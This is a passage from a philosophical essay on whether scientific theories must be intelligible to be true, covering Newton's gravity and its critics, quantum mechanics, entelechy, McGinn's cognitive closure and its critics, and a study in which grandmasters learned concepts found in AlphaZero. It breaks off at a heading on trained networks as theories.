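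Newton's *Principia* (1687) fails that test. It says that any two pieces of matter attract each other with a force that increases with their masses and decreases with the square of the distance between them. Descartes Agonistes' *How Facts & Problems Evolve when Natural Philosophies Change* (2020) points out the odd consequence that the atoms at the centre of a distant star are pulling on every atom in your body, though Newton describes nothing in between that carries the pull. *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy* lists other features that astonished mechanical philosophers. For instance, a push acts on the surface of a body, but gravity also acts on the matter deep inside it.

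In a letter to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz in late 1690, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens called Newton's principle of attraction absurd (*Oeuvres complètes. Tome IX*, 1901). He wondered why Newton had done so many difficult calculations with only this principle to support them. But he thought Newton's account of comets incomparably better than Descartes's. According to the historian Merz (1906), Huygens believed that a material fluid surrounding the earth causes weight. Leibniz proposed something similar in a letter in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome X* (1905), where he attributed weight to surrounding matter that circulates in every direction.

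Leibniz accepted Newton's mathematics and praised part of his argument as a "beautiful discovery". But he held that whenever a thing has some quality, a person who understood both should be able to see how the quality arises from the thing. We can see from the shape of a key why it opens one lock and not another, but nothing in the size, shape or motion of a stone suggests that it will pull on the moon. Leibniz thought that saying bodies attract because they have mass was like saying that fire burns because of its heat. He said it would be a miracle for a planet to circle the sun with nothing pushing it, because a body left to itself flies off in a straight line.

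Samuel Clarke, defending Newton in his correspondence with Leibniz, replied that the means of attraction might be invisible, intangible and non-mechanical. William Eamon's *Gravity* quotes his argument that we could still call it natural, since it acts "regularly and constantly".

### What Newton knew and what he did not

Newton agreed with his critics more than they realised. In January 1693 he asked the theologian Richard Bentley not to credit him with the view that gravity is essential to matter, because its cause "is what I do not pretend to know". He went further in the *Original letter from Isaac Newton to Richard Bentley* of February 1693, calling the idea that one body could act on another through a vacuum, with nothing to convey the force, "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He was sure that some agent caused gravity, but left his readers to consider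 whether it was material.

Twenty years later, Newton added a closing essay to the *Principia*. In this essay, the *General Scholium* (Newton Project), he says that he still has not been able to discover the cause of gravity and will "frame no hypothesis". He considers it enough that gravity exists, follows the laws he has given, and accounts for the motions of the planets and the tides.

Anyone can follow how the law works without knowing the cause. Johannes Kepler had found that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to the cube of its distance. If we treat orbits as circles, we can work out from this how the sun's pull weakens:

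- A planet four times as far out as another takes eight times as long to go round, because 4³ = 64 = 8².
- It covers four times the distance in eight times the time, so it moves at half the speed.
- The acceleration that keeps a body on a circle is its speed squared divided by the radius. For the outer planet this is (½)² ÷ 4, or 1/16, of the inner planet's.

At four times the distance, then, the sun's pull on each kilogram is one-sixteenth as strong. Newton also compared the moon with a falling stone. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth as a stone on the ground, so by the same law it should fall 1/3,600 as far in the same time. A stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second. Dividing by 3,600 gives 1.4 millimetres, which is how far the moon departs from a straight line each second.

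Newton could also say what would happen in cases that never occur, which is how Ylikoski would check a person's understanding. In the letter where he calls action at a distance absurd, Newton tells Bentley what the planets would do if they turned and moved straight away from the sun at their present speeds. Each would climb to twice its distance from the sun and then fall back. If the sun's pull halved at the moment they turned, they would climb forever. So his theory was intelligible to him in the sense that he could see what followed from it, though how gravity acts was unintelligible to him.

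Newton thought it legitimate to stop there. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, quotes him as saying that we can understand how the wheels of a clock depend on one another without knowing why the weight that drives them is heavy. Newton added in a manuscript that if we had to give the cause of every cause, we could not properly explain anything until we reached the first cause. Craig made much the same reply to Dawkins.

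Meanwhile, the theory that everyone could picture was turning out to be wrong. Descartes had said that a whirlpool, or vortex, of fluid carries the planets round the sun. Newton pointed out that the fluid would have to obey two rules that conflict. Each planet speeds up as it nears the sun, and for the fluid to match this, the time a layer takes to go round must increase with the square of its distance from the sun. But for the fluid to carry the different planets at their observed speeds, the time must increase more slowly, as Kepler found. A layer four times as far out would have to take sixteen times as long by the first rule and eight times as long by the second. Comets also cross the planets' paths in all directions, which is hard to explain if a fluid is sweeping everything round. Leibniz tried to reconcile a vortex with the inverse-square law, but physicists eventually gave up on vortices.

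### Did Einstein prove the critics right?

In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained how gravity acts. Matter and energy curve the space-time around them, the curvature determines how other bodies move, and changes in it spread at the speed of light. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) argues that the theory vindicated the mechanical philosophy by removing action at a distance, and that Newton's contemporaries had only lacked the concepts to imagine the mechanism.

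The critics deserve some credit for doubting that a body could act directly on another across empty space, since on Einstein's theory it does not. But their own mechanisms were wrong, because no fluid pushes the planets along. Curved space-time is also nothing like a machine an artisan could build. Leibniz would presumably have asked what about mass makes it curve space-time, and, as Strevens noted, physicists may have no answer.

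Newton's law turned out to be slightly wrong too. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than the law predicts, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. So the part of Newton's theory that people understood was very nearly right, but the part nobody understood, a pull that acts instantly across empty space, was false. Newton had never claimed to believe in such a pull.

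This makes gravity a weaker example for both sides than they tend to assume. Huygens rightly suspected that attraction could not be the full explanation, but he was wrong to think that calculations based on it were a waste of effort. If someone cites Newton to show that a claim can be true even though nobody can make sense of it, it is fair to ask which claim they mean.

### Quantum mechanics

Schrödinger, who complained that nobody could picture matrix mechanics, published a rival theory, wave mechanics, in 1926. It described an electron with a wave, and many physicists preferred it because it used a kind of equation they already knew how to handle. But in the same year he and others showed that the two theories were mathematically equivalent. No experiment could distinguish them, so in this case the fact that physicists found wave mechanics more intelligible was no evidence that it, rather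 than matrix mechanics, was true.

The waves were also harder to picture than they first seemed. One electron's wave spreads through ordinary three-dimensional space, but the wave for two electrons needs six dimensions, and the wave for an iron atom's 26 electrons needs 78.

In 1927 Heisenberg answered Schrödinger by redefining the word *anschaulich* ("intuitive"). He said that we grasp a theory intuitively when we can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have checked that applying it never leads to a contradiction. The first condition is close to de Regt's test of intelligibility. Heisenberg's definition still sets a standard that people can meet or fail to meet.

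His uncertainty principle, from the same paper, is an example. The more narrowly we confine a particle, the wider the range of speeds it may have. For an electron confined to about the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, the spread is at least 580 kilometres per second. A physicist who knows this can see roughly why atoms don't collapse. The nucleus attracts the electron, but confining the electron more closely makes it move faster, which resists further confinement. She can reason this way without picturing the electron's path or doing an exact calculation.

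Physicists agree about how to calculate with quantum mechanics but still disagree about what the calculations describe. If someone fires an electron at a screen, its wave spreads across the screen, but a single spot appears. Physicists all calculate the probability of each spot in the same way. Some think the wave collapses when the electron arrives. Others think every possible spot appears, each in a different branch of the universe. Others think the electron had a definite position all along and the wave guided it, and still others say the wave only describes what we should expect to see. These accounts make the same predictions for most purposes, so the success of quantum mechanics gives little help in choosing between them.

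Perhaps somebody will settle the matter, as Einstein did for gravity. But experiments have already ruled out the kind of answer that Huygens would have liked best. Since the 1970s physicists have measured pairs of widely separated particles and found that their results match more often than they could if each particle carried its own definite properties and nothing passed between them faster than light. (This assumes that the experimenters' choice of what to measure does not depend on the particles.)

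### An intelligible world, or only intelligible theories?

Chomsky thinks Newton's success changed the aim of science. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), he argues that the founders of modern science expected the world itself to be intelligible to us, which for them meant it was a machine. After Newton, scientists gradually settled for intelligible *theories* of a world they could not make sense of.

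Chomsky quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who said that Newton's physics took 40 years to displace Descartes's firmly, even in British universities. John Locke admitted that he could not conceive how matter attracts matter, but said that Newton's book had convinced him not to limit God's power by his own "narrow conceptions". Merz reports that as Newton's philosophy spread, more people followed his editor Roger Cotes, who treated gravity as a basic property of matter, than followed Newton himself. In the eighteenth century the chemist Joseph Black similarly recommended treating chemical affinity, the tendency of certain substances to combine, as a first principle that nobody could explain, and starting by working out its laws. Chomsky thinks that people who study the mind should do the same.

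De Regt describes the same history without seeing it as a retreat. In his view, a theory becomes intelligible when scientists acquire the skills to use it, so the standard changes as their skills do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that his survey covers nearly three centuries of physics, and that neither mechanism nor visualisation made theories intelligible in every period. Ducheyne objects that Huygens could follow Newton's reasoning and calculations, although he had a quite different idea of a proper explanation. De Regt's test for intelligibility can allow for this, since Huygens could see what followed from Newton's theory. Huygens fits less well with De Regt's definition of intelligibility as a value that scientists attach to a theory's useful qualities.

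Chomsky and de Regt can agree that Newton's theory became easy to use. They disagree about whether someone who has mastered it understands the planets or only a theory about them. McGinn (2014) is closer to Chomsky, writing in *Mysterianism Revisited* that we can "grow accustomed to mysteries, but they do not go away". Friedrich Lange, a nineteenth-century historian of materialism whom Chomsky quotes, said that by his time people were so used to forces that they saw no difficulty in one particle acting on another through empty space.

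This seems unfair to the astronomers who came after Newton. They had got used to forces, but they had also learned to explain things, such as why tides are highest around the new and full moon, when the sun and the moon pull along the same line. They didn't know why matter attracts matter, but, as Lipton's example of the moon showed, a person can explain something without being able to explain the explanation.

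The machine world was probably also less intelligible than Chomsky suggests. *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* discusses Newton's reply that gravity is no more mysterious than inertia or impenetrability. Nobody is surprised that a billiard ball moves when another hits it, but the mechanical philosophers had no deeper account of why two balls cannot be in the same place. Bertrand Russell, whom Chomsky cites with approval, thought people would call a world of billiard balls "intelligible" only because it would never surprise them enough to make them realize they did not understand it. If Russell was right, scientists gave up only a familiar picture, and Hempel had already argued that familiarity does not make something an explanation.

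Chomsky and McGinn are right, though, that the question of how gravity acts remained open. Merz counts Michael Faraday among those who kept looking for a mechanism. Faraday's work on magnetism led to the idea of a field, a condition of the space between bodies, and Einstein later used that idea to explain gravity. Physicists would have been wrong to conclude from Newton's success that such questions were pointless.

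### Entelechy

In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the cells of two-cell sea urchin embryos, expecting half-larvae. But each cell could grow into a complete, smaller than usual larva.

Driesch could not see how a machine could do this, since cutting a clock in half does not produce two small clocks. He came to believe that something non-material directs the growth of an embryo, and called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. He described it mostly in negatives, as neither a substance nor a form of energy, and as having no location in space. He thought it could steer the embryo towards its normal form by holding back some of its physical processes and releasing others.

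Driesch's experiment was sound, and nobody at the time had a mechanism that explained it. In that respect he was no worse off than Newton. He compared entelechy with magnetism, which is also invisible. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that physicists have laws they can use to predict when a magnet will attract a piece of iron and how strongly, whereas Driesch had no laws for entelechy.

The top and bottom of a sea urchin egg differ. The first two divisions run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets some of both, and the third division separates top from bottom. When the Swedish biologist Sven Hörstadius later separated the upper cells from the lower ones, the upper half typically became a hollow ball with no gut. Driesch's account gives no reason to expect that entelechy could complete a left half but not a top half. A supporter could say afterwards that entelechy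 needs material from both ends of the egg, but if the upper half had grown into a whole larva, the supporter could have taken that as proof of entelechy's power.

Biologists now explain Driesch's result by signals between cells. For example, what a cell becomes might depend on the concentration of a chemical that is high at one end of the embryo and low at the other. A half-sized embryo that has both ends could then set up the same range over a shorter distance, and so build a smaller version of the whole. Driesch wrongly thought that every physical system is like a clock, which does not repair itself when sawn apart.

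Newton had a theory of this kind. In the last paragraph of the essay that leaves the cause of gravity open, he mentions a "most subtle Spirit" that pervades all solid bodies. He says it makes particles stick together, produces electrical attraction, emits and bends light, and carries sensations along the nerves, but admits that he lacks the experiments needed to establish its laws. Physicists kept his theory of gravity but dropped the spirit, although he did not claim to know the underlying nature of either. A generous reader could call the spirit a good guess, since electrical forces do hold solids together and nerves do carry electrical signals, but Newton said too little about it for anyone to tell whether he was right.

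### Which theories do people remember?

These cases fall into four groups, according to whether the people who proposed a theory could say how the thing it described worked, and what happened to the theory later:

| | Scientists kept it, at least as an approximation | Scientists dropped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its makers could say how it worked | Kinetic theory of gases | Vortices |
| Its makers could not | Newton's gravity, quantum mechanics | Entelechy, Newton's spirit |

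None of the groups is empty, so theories of the second kind are not always false. But the table doesn't show how often they are false, because the examples are not a random sample. People remember theories largely because the theories succeeded. Chomsky quotes the historian Arnold Thackray, who said that John Dalton's ideas about atoms enjoyed "the homage of history" because they worked in chemistry, while the more coherent schemes of Newton's followers did not.

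Suppose scientists have proposed 500 theories whose workings they could not make intelligible, and 10 turned out to be right. If textbooks describe all 10 successes, along with 10 of the 490 failures as warnings, a student who reads them will conclude that half of all such theories were right, when the true figure is 2 per cent.

Even the true figure would have to be compared with the success rate of theories whose makers could explain how they worked, because most theories of every kind fail. Suppose 2 per cent of the theories whose makers could not explain them turned out to be right. If 10 per cent of the others did, a maker's inability to explain a theory would be a bad sign. If only 2 per cent of the others did, it would make no difference.

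Success also changes how intelligible a theory seems. Students spent two centuries learning to reason with forces because Newton's theory worked, and forces came to seem natural to them. Hardly anyone spends years learning to use a theory that has failed. So when we look back, true theories will seem more intelligible than they did when they were new, while false ones will have had less chance to become familiar.

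A historian could avoid some of these problems by listing the theories proposed in a given period, recording which ones contemporaries found unintelligible, and only then looking up what happened to them. She would also need to record what the critics meant by "unintelligible". Otherwise gravity and entelechy would count as the same kind of theory, although only gravity came with a testable law.

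## Could the true account of the mind lie beyond human understanding?

History gives no reliable count of how often theories that nobody understands turn out to be true. But the way human beings evolved may be a reason to expect that some true theories are beyond us. The argument has five steps:

1. The human mind depends on the brain, which is an evolved organ.
2. Every evolved organ has limits on what it can do.
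3. So there are limits on what human minds can understand.
4. Nothing guarantees that every truth falls within those limits.
5. So some truths may be beyond us, and the truth about the mind may be one of them.

Few people who accept evolution will dispute the first step. Our ancestors' brains helped them find food and deal with one another, but understanding how neurons produce thoughts did not help anyone have more children. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes an 1881 letter in which Charles Darwin confessed to a "horrid doubt" about whether we can trust the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals.

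The move from the second step to the third is less secure. Human arms cannot lift a car, but a person with a jack can. Similarly, writing or mathematics may help people understand things they could not understand unaided. The third step therefore follows only if there are some limits that no tool can remove.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that the truth about the mind *may* be beyond us. In 1600 someone could have used it to say the same about the tides. To show that the mind is beyond us, we would need an argument about the mind in particular.

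### Mysteries and bounded minds

In 1975 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In one of his examples, a rat can learn to turn right at every second junction in a maze, but not at every junction whose number is prime, however long it practises, so the prime-number maze is a mystery for the rat. Chomsky suggested that the causes of human behaviour, such as why a person says one thing rather than another, might be a mystery for us. He also thought that the abilities that make us good at some tasks may make us bad at others.

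The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general claim in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its own structure limits the problems it can solve. He pointed out that a general-purpose mind would have such limits, just as a mind made of specialised parts would. A general-purpose mind that built all its ideas out of sensations, for example, could not think of anything that sensations cannot supply. There will be some thoughts humans cannot have as long as the way we are made determines which concepts we can form.

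Fodor's claim that there are thoughts humans cannot think is plausible, but it leaves open which thoughts those are. A mind with such limits might still grasp every true theory of the mind, just as a person who can count only in even numbers can still count as high as she likes.

Some things we will never know are not mysteries in Chomsky's sense. Vlerick and Boudry set three conditions for cognitive closure: the obstacle must lie in our minds, it must be impossible to overcome even in principle, and it must cut us off completely. The edge of the visible universe does not meet the first condition, because a much cleverer being in the same place could not see past it either.

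### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn set out an argument about the mind in particular in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* The problem is how billions of neurons, none of which feels anything, can together produce an experience such as seeing yellow. McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real.

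McGinn also imagines a "Humean mind", in which every idea is a copy of something the senses have presented. Hume thought human minds were like this, but McGinn disagrees. A Humean mind could notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated, and could wonder why. But it could never form the idea of a molecule, so it could never find out. McGinn concludes that a mind can recognise a problem without being able to solve it.

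He then argues that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, accounts for consciousness. We know that brain states cause conscious states. If nothing explained this, we would have to accept it as a brute fact or a miracle, and he finds both implausible. He compares consciousness with life. Living things arose from lifeless matter, so he thinks there must be a natural explanation, even if we never find it.

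Most of the paper is about why we cannot form a concept of P. There seem to be two places to look for P, our own experience and the brain.

A person with a headache can learn a lot about the pain by introspection, but not how it depends on her brain. Practice will not change this, and neither will thinking hard about the concept of pain, just as thinking about the concept of life would not have revealed the chemistry of cells.

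McGinn adds an argument about bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. We cannot conceive of what this is like for the bat. He says a theory could not make it intelligible to us how the bat's brain produces these experiences unless we understood the experiences themselves. Since we cannot understand them, we cannot have the theory. This argument would rule out a general theory of consciousness but, as McGinn allows, not a theory of human consciousness alone.

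If we look at a living brain instead, we can see its shape, colour and texture, but not what its owner is experiencing. McGinn asks readers to imagine perceiving something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. He thinks this is because our senses present things as laid out in space. We can understand why water is liquid because water is made of molecules arranged in space. But an experience does not seem to be made of smaller parts in this way.

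Scientists often infer the existence of things they cannot perceive, so we might still be able to infer P. McGinn gives two reasons for thinking we cannot. The first is that we form new concepts by extending old ones. For example, we get the idea of a molecule by imagining an ordinary object made much smaller. If we extend what we observe in the brain in this way, we only get more things of the same kind, which explain consciousness no better.

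The second is that we infer only what we need to explain the data. If the data are that certain neurons fired and blood flowed to a certain region, other physical events will explain them. A scientist can explain these data without mentioning consciousness, so she doesn't need the property that explains consciousness either.

### Gaps in the argument

McGinn's second reason assumes that the data come only from the brain. But suppose a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and the patient reports a flash of yellow. The surgeon has data about both the brain and the experience, and wants to know why they occur together. McGinn himself relies on such correlations when he argues that P exists. He could reply that we can infer that *something* links the brain with the flash without having a concept of what it is. That seems right, but then his case depends mainly on the first reason.

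Physics casts doubt on the first reason. The quantum wave for an iron atom's electrons needs 78 dimensions and is not a small version of anything we have seen. McGinn also says that our mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection. He uses this to suggest that a mind that formed *all* its concepts without perception or introspection, perhaps God's, could understand how consciousness depends on the brain. But humans can do mathematics, and McGinn does not show that we could never reach P by combining it with what we learn from patients and their brains.

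In a 1993 book, McGinn gave a more specific account of how our minds are limited. According to Vlerick and Boudry, he proposed that we understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine. We can understand a clock this way, but McGinn claims that conscious states do not break down into parts of the brain. If we have no other way of understanding things, this would explain why consciousness baffles us. In a later blog post, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn calls closure a "biological law" but admits that the explanations suggested for it are not very impressive. Arias Domínguez (2019) argues in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that the closure thesis is an intuition rather than a proper argument, and says that McGinn acknowledges this.

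Another objection is that McGinn contradicts himself. If nothing laid out in space could explain consciousness, and the brain is laid out in space, it is hard to see how a natural property of the brain could explain it. In *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, Işıkgil (2017) discusses a similar charge by the philosopher Erhan Demircioglu, who says that McGinn's reasons for closure conflict with his claim that a natural solution exists. Işıkgil finds no contradiction, because McGinn can say that the brain has properties that our senses cannot present, though he then has to admit that we know almost nothing about them.

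### Does P explain consciousness?

McGinn calls his approach to consciousness "naturalistic but not constructive", meaning that he believes there is a natural explanation but cannot supply it. He thinks this is enough to remove the *philosophical* problem. If we know that some ordinary property of the brain produces consciousness, we don't have to believe in miracles or deny that we are conscious. In his view, the way consciousness depends on the brain is in reality no stranger than the way bile depends on the liver.

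Suppose someone in 1800 had said that a natural process, which he could not describe, produced the eyes of eagles and the wings of bats. He would have been right, and he might have had good reasons for saying so, such as the success of natural explanations elsewhere. But he would not have explained the eyes or the wings. He could not have said why bats' wings contain the same bones as human hands. Darwin later explained this by common descent.

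The sentence "some property of the brain produces consciousness" is in the same position. If it is true, on Craver's view P itself is the explanation, but we learn from the sentence only that an explanation exists. It does not help us work out whether a crab is conscious or which patients will wake during surgery. It may reassure people who already expect a natural explanation, but it will not reassure anyone who suspects a miracle, since McGinn's main reason for believing in P is that he finds miracles unacceptable.

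### If we can ask the question

Dennett thinks McGinn's comparison between us and other animals is misleading, because people wonder about consciousness while monkeys don't wonder about electrons. He uses Jorge Luis Borges's story of the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. One of those books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could write in under 500 pages of short English sentences. We can in principle understand each sentence, so Dennett asks why we could not understand the book.

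Even the best book in the library might not be any good. The library also contains the best ten-word account of how to build a nuclear reactor, and nobody could build one from it. If an account of consciousness requires a concept that can't be expressed in English, no English book will contain it. An author could introduce a new word for the concept, but would have to define it using words we already understand. And even if we understood every sentence, we might not see how the sentences fit together, like the person Strevens describes who knows every proposition in Newton's explanation of the orbits but can't follow the derivation.

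*On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* also replies to Dennett by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. It argues that his objection does not affect the analogy with the non-linguistic closure of animals. But Dennett is right that language makes a large difference. People can tell one another what they have worked out, whereas nobody can tell a monkey about electrons, so the limits of monkeys are weak evidence about ours.

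The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further than Dennett. He thinks it is a "conceptual truth" that if we can formulate a problem, we can also formulate its solution. His reason is roughly that understanding a question means knowing what would count as an answer.

This works well for some questions. If I ask who wrote an anonymous letter, I know the answer will be a person. But people who wondered why heated gases press harder on their containers could not have listed the possible answers before anyone had thought of molecules. They knew only what an answer would have to do, such as fit the measured pressures. Kriegel can say that they were still *able* to form the idea of a molecule, since people eventually did. But then his principle means that we will always be able to form whatever ideas we need, which sounds more like an optimistic prediction than a truth about the meaning of "question".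 *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a reply to Kriegel, finds neither his criticism of McGinn nor his direct argument convincing. Even if his principle is true, some truths about the mind may answer questions we cannot ask.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any being able to create explanations can in principle reach any explanation. He draws on a fact about computers. An adding machine can do only a few things, but a slightly more complex machine with enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. A faster computer finishes sooner but can't compute anything more.

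Deutsch thinks a large gap separates humans from dogs, because people can create explanations and dogs cannot. He sees no further gap between us and a superior alien. If the alien only thinks faster or remembers more, we can make up the difference with machines. He considers it an appeal to the supernatural to claim that the alien could understand things we never could, however much help we had.

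This is a good reply to anyone who ranks minds from rats to monkeys to humans and assumes that there must be higher levels. Someone who had only seen adding machines would also think that the levels of computers went on forever.

But the fact about computers concerns running programs, and a person can run a program without understanding it. If the alien's thoughts were a computation, I could, given enough time, copy out every step on paper and still have no idea what the alien was thinking about. Deutsch would say that I could then create an explanation of what was on the paper. Perhaps I could, but McGinn denies this, and nobody has proved it the way mathematicians have proved results about computers.

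Deutsch's conclusion also applies only if we have enough time and memory. If it would take someone 10,000 years to absorb the true theory of the mind, nobody would ever understand it, even though it would not be closed to us in McGinn's sense.

### Using a theory that never feels natural

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of conflating two kinds of closure. We are *representationally* closed to a property if we can never produce the true theory of it, and *psychologically* closed to that theory if we can never grasp it intuitively. They think McGinn's arguments show at most psychological closure, although he needs to show representational closure.

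We could be in any of four situations. We might have the true theory and grasp it, as with the kinetic theory of gases. We might lack the true theory and be unable to grasp it even if someone gave it to us. Vlerick and Boudry say McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. We might grasp a theory that is false, as phlogiston chemists did. Or we might have the true theory without grasping it. Vlerick and Boudry's example is quantum superposition, which they describe as a particle being in two places at once. This may never feel natural to anyone, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave.

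Their criticism fits part of McGinn's argument well. When he says that no perceptible property of the brain would ever stop us being baffled, he is predicting how people will feel. We could discover how consciousness works and still feel baffled. McGinn disagrees, saying that if God offered us P "on a plate", we would no longer be baffled.

The criticism is less fair to the rest of his argument, because his claims about how we extend old concepts and infer new ones concern which theories we can come up with, not how we would feel about them afterwards. Vlerick and Boudry are right that these claims still do not show that all future science will fail, and they do not claim to have shown that it will succeed.

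Their fourth situation also covers two different cases. Physicists who find superposition bizarre can still see roughly what will happen in a new experiment, so they understand quantum theory in de Regt's sense and lack only the feeling that it is natural. A person who owned a printed copy of the true theory of the mind, but could not follow any of it, would also have the theory without grasping it. Quantum mechanics shows that the first case is possible and does little harm to science, but not that the second would amount to having an explanation.

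### Which limits can people overcome?

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all limits alike. *The end of science?* (2023) argues that the view of McGinn and his allies is less modest than it looks. It distinguishes limits on what we can represent from limits on what we can imagine, the limits of unaided brains from those of brains with tools, and hard limits from soft ones. For judging theories, it is useful to separate limits of memory and time, of imagination, and of the concepts we can form.

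Writing and machines help us overcome limits of memory and time. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by the usual method takes 36 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. Hardly anyone can keep all of that in their head, but a ten-year-old can do it with a pencil. Machines let us do much longer calculations, but they help us *understand* the result only if somebody can find a summary short enough to take in.

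Mathematics often lets us learn about things we cannot imagine. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but we can calculate the distance between its opposite corners. If the sides have length 1, this distance is √2 (about 1.41) for a square and √3 (about 1.73) for a cube. Each new dimension adds 1 under the square root, so for a four-dimensional cube the distance is √4, or 2.

Limits on concepts are harder to judge. A five-year-old cannot understand relativity, but may be able to at twenty, with good teachers. A person blind from birth can learn which wavelengths of light people call red and use the word correctly, but McGinn thinks such a person cannot grasp what it is like to see red. No amount of teaching seems to give a monkey the concept of an electron. We may be unable to tell which of these cases we are in, because a concept we have not learned yet and one we could never learn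 are equally absent from our thoughts.

Teaching is the most obvious way to get a new concept, but it normally requires a teacher who already has the concept. If P is beyond all humans, no human can teach it. A machine that has learned something no human knows could in principle teach it to us, and chess is a convenient place to try this.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the patterns in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach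 them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network holds a list of activations, and one layer the researchers studied has 16,384 of them. AlphaZero also looks ahead at many sequences of moves and chooses one. The researchers searched for a simple weighting of the activations that scored the chosen sequence at least as high as the rejected ones at every step. They treated each such weighting as a possible concept, assuming it captured some reason for the choice.

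They then filtered the concepts in two stages. First they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions illustrating a concept, and tested whether it could learn the right moves from examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Next they removed the 27.1 per cent of remaining concepts that they could not reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. By these figures, only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 concepts would survive both stages.

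The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
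| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which does not match the scores.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero moved the bishop there too, but first used it to threaten something else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. This seemingly pointless detour mattered because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king. Several moves later, White could therefore give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

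Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for the average, which seems too small. Given these results, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be more than twice its standard error, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests.

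The cause of the gain is also unclear. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. Or the grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles had strange answers, and so looked for strange moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. A control group of players who studied randomly chosen positions could have settled the question, but the researchers did not include one. They did make this comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, and the copy that studied random positions improved much less. They call the study a proof of concept.

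If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, a program taught them something that nobody could fully put into words. The researchers could describe the concept behind the bishop's detour only vaguely, as a way of exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term aims. But we learn little from this about McGinn's P. The ingredients of AlphaZero's plan, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, were already familiar to chess players, and only the combination was new. The researchers also kept only concepts that at least one other learner could pick up, so the study was not designed to find any concepts that no human could learn.

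### What a limit would excuse

If McGinn is right and P is beyond us, nobody should be surprised or embarrassed that they can't explain how brains produce consciousness. Their failure to understand a theory of consciousness would also be little reason to think it false, as in the earlier example of experts who usually fail to grasp true theories.

But people with conflicting theories can use the same excuse. Suppose one person says that P belongs to single neurons, another that it belongs only to whole brains, and a third that an immaterial soul produces consciousness in a way no human can grasp. All three can blame our limited minds when we fail to understand their claims, and they cannot all be right. McGinn compares his view to that of theologians who accept that some of God's properties are beyond human understanding. He prefers a natural property to a soul because he rejects the supernatural,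 not because human minds have limits, so he has to defend that preference on other grounds.

People who offer a large trained network as a theory of human thought may also say that the mind is too complicated for us to understand. It may be, but that would be equally true if their network were wrong and a rival with quite different weights were right. To choose between the two, a psychologist could give both a task that neither had seen and compare their predictions with what people do.

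## Is a trained network a theory of the behaviour it reproduces?

Psychologists first faced this question around 1990, over a network that pronounced short English words. It resembled human readers in many ways, and over the next decade psychologists argued whether such a network was a theory or only a machine that could do the task.

### A network that learned to read aloud

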